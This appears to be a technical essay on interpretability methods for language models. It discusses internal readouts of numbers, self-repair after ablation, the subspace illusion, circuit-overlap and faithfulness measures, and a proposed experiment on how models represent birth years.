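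These results may all mean that numbers enter the J-space when the model has calculated them and needs them for another step or an answer, while numbers it reads directly from the prompt mostly don't. That would explain why 21 and 42 can be swapped but 4, 17 and the number words can't, and why the character count appears only when a question requires it. The partial effect of 7 shows that the division isn't strict.

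### Coarse words beside exact numbers

If the J-space held coarse judgements and other parts of the model handled exact numbers, words such as "before" and "after" should sometimes appear in the readout while the model calculates a date outside the J-space. The study reports no such case, but a few of its examples are similar.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote the five numbers while "halfway" and "done" appeared in the readout. Neither word was in the prompt or the answer. The words describe the model's rough progress, while its output gave the exact position. The researchers didn't edit these words, so it's unclear whether the model uses them to decide when to stop or derives them from an exact count and never uses them. Replacing "halfway" with "done" after the number three would be a simple test.

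A prompt about medication comes closer to a judgement about a limit. In one version, the user reported taking 1,000 mg of Tylenol, a standard dose, and in the other, 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose. Later in the same sentence, the readout contained "safe", "safely" and "maximum" for the smaller dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the larger one. The prompt gave the exact dose, so the model didn't have to calculate it, but it did have to relate the dose to a safe amount. The result was a coarse assessment that the model was ready to put into words. At the same point, a base model, trained on text but not yet as an assistant, showed only words such as "pain" and "feels" for both doses.

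Coarse information can also stay out of the J-space. When the researchers asked the model to continue a passage that required a past-tense verb, "past" never appeared in the readout, although the model's predictions were in the correct tense. "Past" did appear when they asked the model when the events took place. The result for line length was similar, but involved a number instead of a coarse category. Both results suggest that whether information enters the J-space depends more on the task than on how precise the information is.

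Coarse and exact information combine most clearly in a feature that Lindsey and colleagues had identified in their study of addition. The feature responds to sums that end in 95. When the researchers applied the J-lens to its input weights, they found two groups of numbers, those ending in 5 and those whose last two digits are near 95. On the output side, it promotes numbers ending in 95 and suppresses their competitors. The feature therefore combines a rough range with a last digit to select a more precise result, as the mixed case predicts. This evidence comes from the feature's weights, so it shows what the feature is set up to do but not how much any particular answer depends on it.

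The researchers also removed the J-space more broadly, by deleting the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token position in a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. Performance barely fell on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding the odd one out, but it collapsed on reasoning that required several unstated steps. On school mathematics problems, it fell much more when the model had to answer immediately than when it could write out its working.

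Whether performance survives without the J-space probably depends at least as much on how many steps the model must hold internally as on how precise the answer must be. The same kind of exact answer was more robust when the model could write down intermediate results. The coarse and exact tasks also differed in how many steps they required, and the coarse tasks included no comparisons between quantities matched to the mathematics problems, so the results don't isolate the effect of precision.

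### Nanda's replication

Nanda's review in Dehaene and colleagues includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The arithmetic result didn't replicate. That limits how far the step-by-step readouts from the Claude models can be generalised, but doesn't necessarily mean that Qwen calculates differently.

The failure may be due to tokenization, since, as Nanda points out, many models have no single token for such numbers. If Qwen 3.6 27B splits numbers into digits, as earlier Qwen models do, the readout couldn't produce 21 or 42 even if the model represented both clearly.

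The workspace study's appendix describes an extension, the "template lens", that could help separate these explanations. It builds a vector for a word from the model's average activations just before that word would appear, so it can handle words that span several tokens. The J-lens became much less successful as words grew longer, but the template lens didn't. In one example, swapping the templates for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. The researchers built templates for about 12,700 common words. Templates for multi-digit numbers could show whether Qwen represents 21 and 42 midway through the calculation, although the template lens sometimes skips intermediate steps and shows the final answer too early.

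## How interventions can mislead about shared mechanisms

An edit that changes too little can make a shared mechanism look separate, and the line-break swap may have changed too little. Several other problems can have the same effect, and a few can make separate mechanisms look shared.

### When later components compensate

When an experimenter disables one component of a model, later components often make up for part of the loss, which is called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B, using factual prompts, such as which sport a player plays. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt. In some cases a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less. When the replaced layer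 was one of the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Self-repair can make a shared component look as if it serves only one task. Suppose a component adds 4 to the right answer's score both when a model compares a date and when it states the year. The right answer normally leads by 3 in the comparison and by 1 for the year:

| State of the model | Lead in the comparison | Lead for the year |
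| --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 3 | 1 |
| Component disabled, no repair | −1 | −3 |
| Component disabled, 70% repaired | 1.8 | −0.2 |

Because of repair, the model gets only the year wrong instead of both answers, which looks like a single dissociation. But the lead in score fell by 1.2 for both answers, so both depend equally on the component. Recording scores is therefore safer than counting correct answers.

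The share of a lost contribution that a model restores varies, so an experimenter can't assume it is always 70%. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) disabled single attention heads in several models on ordinary text. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the right token's score, and disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. They found that repair was incomplete on average but varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Repair could easily be stronger for comparisons than for years, or the reverse.

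Some of this repair is a side effect of normalisation. Before producing its output, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Disabling a head often makes the stream smaller, so everything else in it counts for more. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution. Repair also comes from neurons that partly cancel earlier components. If a component adds 1 to a score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the component lowers the score by only 0.3.

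Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that it does, and that it resembles this kind of cancellation. They changed the neurons most responsible for true-or-false judgements in four models by controlled amounts. Of the 81 later directions they examined, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those opposed the original signal. On their account, self-repair happens because this existing opposition weakens, not because the model switches on a backup.

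An experimenter can test whether other components compensate for disabled ones by freezing the components that would compensate. Gong, Lu and colleagues did this with GPT-2 small in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), using sentences where the model has to name the person receiving something. Three attention heads normally help to supply the right name. Disabling all three lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution. Freezing the backup heads at their original outputs then lowered the lead by another 0.57.

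Suppose a model can still make a comparison after losing a component it needs to state the year. The experimenter can then freeze any components whose contribution to the comparison has grown, which removes only what these backups added after the damage. If the comparison now fails, the undamaged model relied on the lost component for the comparison too.

### Incomplete and unequal edits

An edit can also miss part of what it is meant to change. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Ahmad and colleagues found one neuron that carried about 53% of the true-or-false judgement. When they set it to its value for the opposite statement, the right answer's lead, summed over a true statement and a false one, fell from 7.78 to 3.67. The right answer was still ahead on average, so an experimenter who only counted changed answers could have missed most of the neuron's influence. As Nanda pointed out for ablations,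 what remains may be enough to answer an easy coarse question.

The same edit can be stronger in one task than in another. Ahmad and colleagues measure its strength relative to a component's natural values on two matched prompts. If $m$ is the midpoint of those values, $\Delta$ is the second value minus the first, and the experimenter sets the component to $v$ on the first prompt, the strength is

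$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

A strength of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 gives it the other prompt's value. Now suppose an experimenter sets a component to zero in both tasks:

| Task | Value for 1969 | Value for 1981 | λ when set to zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the date with 1975 | 4 | 2 | −3 |
| State the year | 1 | −1 | 0 |

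In the first task, the edit pushes the component well past its value for 1981, while in the second it only removes the component's information about the year. The comparison might change while the stated year stays the same simply because the comparison's edit was stronger.

Models may also undo an edit soon after it is made. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven open model families, layers often reverse part of what the previous layer added. When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. It almost completely reversed some directions and reinforced others. Numbers and dates were among the tokens where these reversals happened most often.

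An edit to a date in one layer could largely disappear in the next. If the next layer largely undid edits along the direction for the last digit but reinforced edits along the direction for the rough date, edits of equal size would have very different effects on the two answers. This is speculative, but an experimenter can check how much of each edit remains a few layers later.

### Damage that reaches both answers

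The opposite mistake is to conclude that two answers depend on the same number because one edit damages both. The edit may have disrupted something else the model needs for both answers, such as recognising the person's name. Rushing and Nanda also warn that ablation can put a model into states that no input would produce, where its behaviour is hard to interpret. They suggest avoiding zero ablation, which can greatly change the size of the residual stream.

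If an edit to a model makes it answer wrongly about both a person's exact birth year and the rough period they were born in, that is weak evidence that the two answers depend on a shared number. Two new answers that fit the same date would be much better evidence. Asking about something unrelated to dates, such as the person's nationality, would show whether the edit causes general damage.

Random ablations provide a further check if they do as much damage as the original ablation. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets that matched their original three in depth and in how much disabling them changed the output. They tested whether disabling each of the 16 closest matches also revealed the backup heads. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, these sets scored 0.40 on average, compared with 0.94 for the original heads. The backups responded to the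 loss of those particular heads and not just to damage in general.

### The subspace illusion

Swapping a small part of an activation avoids much of this general damage, but it can create an effect that the model doesn't normally produce. Suppose, for example, that an activation contains two numbers, $a$ and $b$. The first is −1 for 1969 and 1 for 1981, but no later component uses it. The second can affect the comparison, but it is 0 for every year. The model compares dates using a third number elsewhere, $c$, which is −1 for 1969 and 1 for 1981. It answers "after" when $c + 2b$ is positive.

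An experimenter takes the activation for 1969 and swaps in its coordinate for 1981 along the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. This coordinate rises from $-1/\sqrt{2}$ to $1/\sqrt{2}$, which adds 1 to both $a$ and $b$:

| What the experimenter swaps | a | b | c + 2b | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | −1 | 0 | −1 | before |
| a only | 1 | 0 | −1 | before |
| b only | −1 | 0 | −1 | before |
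| Both a and b | 1 | 0 | −1 | before |
| The coordinate along v | 0 | 1 | 1 | after |

The last swap produces the right answer for 1981, even though the model uses neither $a$ nor $b$ to compare dates. The swap converts a difference in $a$, which has no effect, into a change in $b$ that never occurs on ordinary inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem, now known as the subspace illusion.

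The illusion matters here because researchers often find directions by training them to change an answer. A single direction trained to change both the comparison and the stated year might work through two unused pathways, one to each answer, which would make two separate numbers look like one. One warning sign is a partial swap that has a larger effect than swapping the whole activation, as in the last two rows of the table.

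Wu and colleagues dispute the argument, and Ahmad and colleagues still cite the question as contested in 2026. Not every direction that resembles $v$ should be dismissed. If a model spreads a number over many neurons, later layers will probably read some of them only weakly, and others will vary little with the number. A direction that follows the real number can include both kinds. Whether $b$ appears unused also depends on which inputs the experimenter has tried.

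### Comparing the circuits for two tasks

Instead of editing one number, researchers can find a circuit for each task and measure how much the two circuits overlap. A common measure is intersection over union, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|E_A \cap E_B|}{|E_A \cup E_B|}$$

The measured overlap between two circuits depends on how many connections the researchers keep. If they keep 25 for each task and 5 are shared, the overlap is 5 of 45 distinct connections, or 11%. If they keep 50 for each task and 30 are shared, it is 43%. Larger circuits also overlap more by chance. Two random circuits that each contain 2.5% of a model's connections should overlap by about 1.3%, but two that each contain half of them should overlap by 33%.

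Whether two circuits appear to overlap also depends on the baseline, the altered prompt that researchers compare with the original. A component that behaves identically on both prompts gets a score of zero. If the original date is 1969 and the altered one is 1989, a component for the last digit won't appear in the circuit for the stated year. That circuit will mostly contain components for the rough date, so it may look much like the circuit for comparisons. If the altered date is 1968, the rough date hardly changes, and the two circuits may look separate.

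Whether two tasks appear to share a mechanism also depends on the size of the unit researchers compare. Two tasks might use the same attention head but different directions in its output. The tasks then share a component if researchers compare whole heads, but not if they compare directions. Similarly, one head might send a date to different MLP layers in each task, so the tasks would share the head but none of its outgoing connections.

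To find out whether an overlap matters, researchers can test one task's circuit on another task. They run the model on a prompt from task A and keep the connections in task B's circuit at their normal values. All the other connections get their values from the altered version of the same prompt. If $m$ is a measure of how strongly the model prefers the right answer, the circuit's faithfulness on each pair of prompts is

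$$F(A,B) = \frac{m_{\text{circuit B}} - m_{\text{altered}}}{m_{\text{normal}} - m_{\text{altered}}}$$

A faithfulness score of 1 means that B's circuit fully restores the model's performance on task A, and 0 means that it restores none. But a low score doesn't show that the tasks share nothing. Suppose comparing dates and stating years both use the same 20 connections to retrieve a date, and each task then uses 20 connections of its own to produce the answer. The comparison circuit would retrieve the date but lack the connections that turn it into a stated year, so it might score close to 0 on the year task. The separate-readouts hypothesis therefore predicts low faithfulness even though both answers are based on the same number.

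### Language and arithmetic

In *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025) recorded activations for ordinary text and simple equations. In Gemma-2-9b-it, a linear classifier perfectly separated the two in every layer after the embeddings. But it also perfectly separated equations written in digits from the same equations written in words, so clear separation doesn't require different kinds of calculation. It placed word problems on the language side, even though they need arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues recommended a causal test and suggested looking for interventions that damage only language or only reasoning.

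*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compares circuits for ten tasks in three Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each circuit initially consisted of the top 2.5% of connections for its task. Overlap was generally low, but it was relatively high between arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in words, and between two tasks that converted expressions from one notation to the other without calculating.

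The cross-task tests gave a more detailed picture. These are some of the faithfulness scores for Qwen3-8B:

| Circuit kept | Arithmetic in digits | Arithmetic in words | Verb agreement | "He" or "she" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Word problems | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Writing an expression in words | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
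| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.13 | 0.48 |
| "He" or "she" | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 1.01 |

The circuits for arithmetic written in digits and in words were almost interchangeable, although the earlier study found that the two kinds of equation form separate clusters. The circuit for word problems also worked about as well on plain arithmetic as the circuit for plain arithmetic did. The two studies used mostly different models, and Qwen3-8B solved only 36.8% of the word problems. Even so, separate clusters of inputs are poor evidence of separate circuits.

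Kisako and colleagues conclude that language and arithmetic largely use different circuits, but their scores support this much better in one direction than in the other. In Qwen3-8B, arithmetic circuits restored almost none of the performance on the two grammar tasks, while the grammar circuits restored about 40% as much arithmetic performance as the arithmetic circuit did. The separation was clearer in Gemma-2-2B, where the grammar circuits scored only 0.02 and 0.07 on arithmetic in digits, compared with 0.41 for the arithmetic circuit.

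The circuit for writing an expression in words scored 0.48 on arithmetic, even though writing an expression in words needs no calculation. Kisako and colleagues suspect that keeping a fixed 2.5% of connections gave this easy task more than it needed. They also tried keeping 5%, and then the smallest circuit for each task that scored above 0.85 on that task. With the last method, the two conversion circuits worked less well on other tasks. The broad separation between language and arithmetic appeared under all three definitions.

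Scoring only part of an answer can also make circuits look more similar than they are. In one task, the model had to choose which part of an expression such as 6 + 2 × 5 to calculate first. When the researchers scored only the first token of the answer, the verb-agreement circuit restored about half as much performance as the task's own circuit, but its score fell when they scored the whole answer. Scoring only the first token would be a serious problem for dates, because 1969 and 1981 have the same first two digits.

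These tests kept one circuit and altered the rest of the model. A double dissociation requires disabling the arithmetic circuit and checking whether grammar survives, then doing the reverse, and the tests did neither. The tasks also required no coarse judgements about quantities, so the results can't show whether comparisons and exact numbers share a mechanism.

### More than one circuit can fit

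A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without being the only one that does. Suppose two components, $s$ and $b$, each have an activation of 1, and the model's output is

$$\text{output} = \min(1,\ s+b)$$

Disabling either $s$ or $b$ leaves the output at 1, while disabling both reduces it to 0. A circuit containing only $s$ or only $b$ also reproduces the output. If a search happens to return $s$ for comparisons and $b$ for stated years, the two circuits won't overlap, although the model uses both components for both tasks. If it returns $s$ for both tasks, they will overlap completely.

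Gong and colleagues proved that a backup component and a useless one can have the same activation, the same effect when disabled alone and the same derivative, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change. No score based only on those measurements can distinguish them. Disabling the main component first reveals the difference, because the backup then affects the output and the useless component still doesn't.

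Méloux and colleagues (2025) and Sutter and colleagues (2025) raise the broader problem that several circuits, or several mappings from activations to the steps of an algorithm, can fit the same behaviour. A mapping can even contain information that the model doesn't use. Suppose an activation identifies Karl Popper but contains nothing about his birth year. A flexible enough mapping could memorise that Popper was born in 1902 and Albert Einstein in 1879. An experimenter could then "change the year" by replacing Popper with Einstein, and the model's answers would change as expected, even though the birth years were stored in the mapping and not in the activation.

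One reply is to permit only simple mappings, such as a few linear directions, which can't memorise as many dates. This helps only if the experimenter has enough data, since many directions could have fitted Cacioli's 26 numbers perfectly. Another reply is to test the mapping on new people, whose dates it can't have memorised. Neither reply guarantees a unique explanation, because two linear directions could both work on new people if the model stores the date twice. The experimenter therefore also has to edit the two directions separately and together.

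### An experiment on dates

An experiment on birth years could distinguish the three hypotheses while avoiding most of these problems. It needs a model that reliably states people's birth years and compares them with a given year. The experimenter would find the relevant directions and components using one group of people, then test them on a different group.

The two kinds of question should tolerate equal errors. For Popper, they could be:

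| Error that changes the answer | Choice between years | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 years | 1902 or 1903? | Was he born before 1903? |
| 12.5 years | 1902 or 1927? | Was he born before 1915? |

For the choices, the experimenter would again ask an open question and compare the probabilities of the two years. The open question also shows whether an edit has produced a third year.

The next step is to fit two sets of linear directions to the activations at people's names, one for the years the model states and one for its comparisons. The experimenter then moves Popper's activation gradually towards that of someone born later, such as Stephen Hawking (1942), along one set of directions at a time:

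$$h_k = h_{\text{Popper}} + k\,P\,(h_{\text{Hawking}} - h_{\text{Popper}})$$

The matrix $P$ keeps only the part of the difference along the chosen directions. The experimenter increases $k$ from 0 to 1 in small steps, asks every question after each step, and checks whether the comparison with 1915 changes when the stated year reaches 1915. Stopping at 1 is sensible because Ahmad and colleagues found that responses levelled off beyond the natural range.

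The experimenter then repeats each edit while clamping the other set of directions, holding the activation along them at its original value. If both answers use the same number, the two sets should largely coincide, and clamping one should cancel an edit to the other. If there are two numbers, the experimenter can still change one while the other is clamped. Imperfectly fitted directions could produce a small difference even with a single number. Fitting the stated-year directions twice, on different people, would show how large a difference to expect.

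The last step is to disable the later components that turn the date into a stated year, and separately those that produce the comparison. After each ablation, the experimenter freezes any component whose contribution to the other answer has grown, to prevent self-repair. The hypotheses predict these results:

| Intervention | One route | Separate readouts | Separate representations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
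| Shift the stated-year directions | Both answers change together | Both answers change together | Only the year changes |
| Shift the comparison directions | Both answers change together | Both answers change together | Only the comparison changes |
| Shift the stated-year directions, clamp the comparison directions | Neither changes | Neither changes | Only the year changes |
| Shift the comparison directions, clamp the stated-year directions | Neither changes | Neither changes | Only the comparison changes |
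| Disable the components that produce the stated year | Both fail | Only the year fails | Only the year fails |
| Disable the components that produce the comparison | Only the comparison fails | Only the comparison fails | Only the comparison fails |

The first four rows separate the hypothesis of two representations from the other two. The fifth distinguishes one route from separate readouts, because under the one-route hypothesis the comparison needs the finished year. All three hypotheses predict the same result in the last row, but it confirms that this kind of ablation can make the comparison fail. Without that check, if the comparison still worked in the fifth row, it might only mean that the comparison is hard to damage.

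If shifting the comparison directions changed both the comparison and the stated year, but changed only the comparison when the stated-year directions were held fixed, the model would probably have a rough date that feeds into a separate exact one. Shifting the rough date should then also change the stated year, but only by whole decades.
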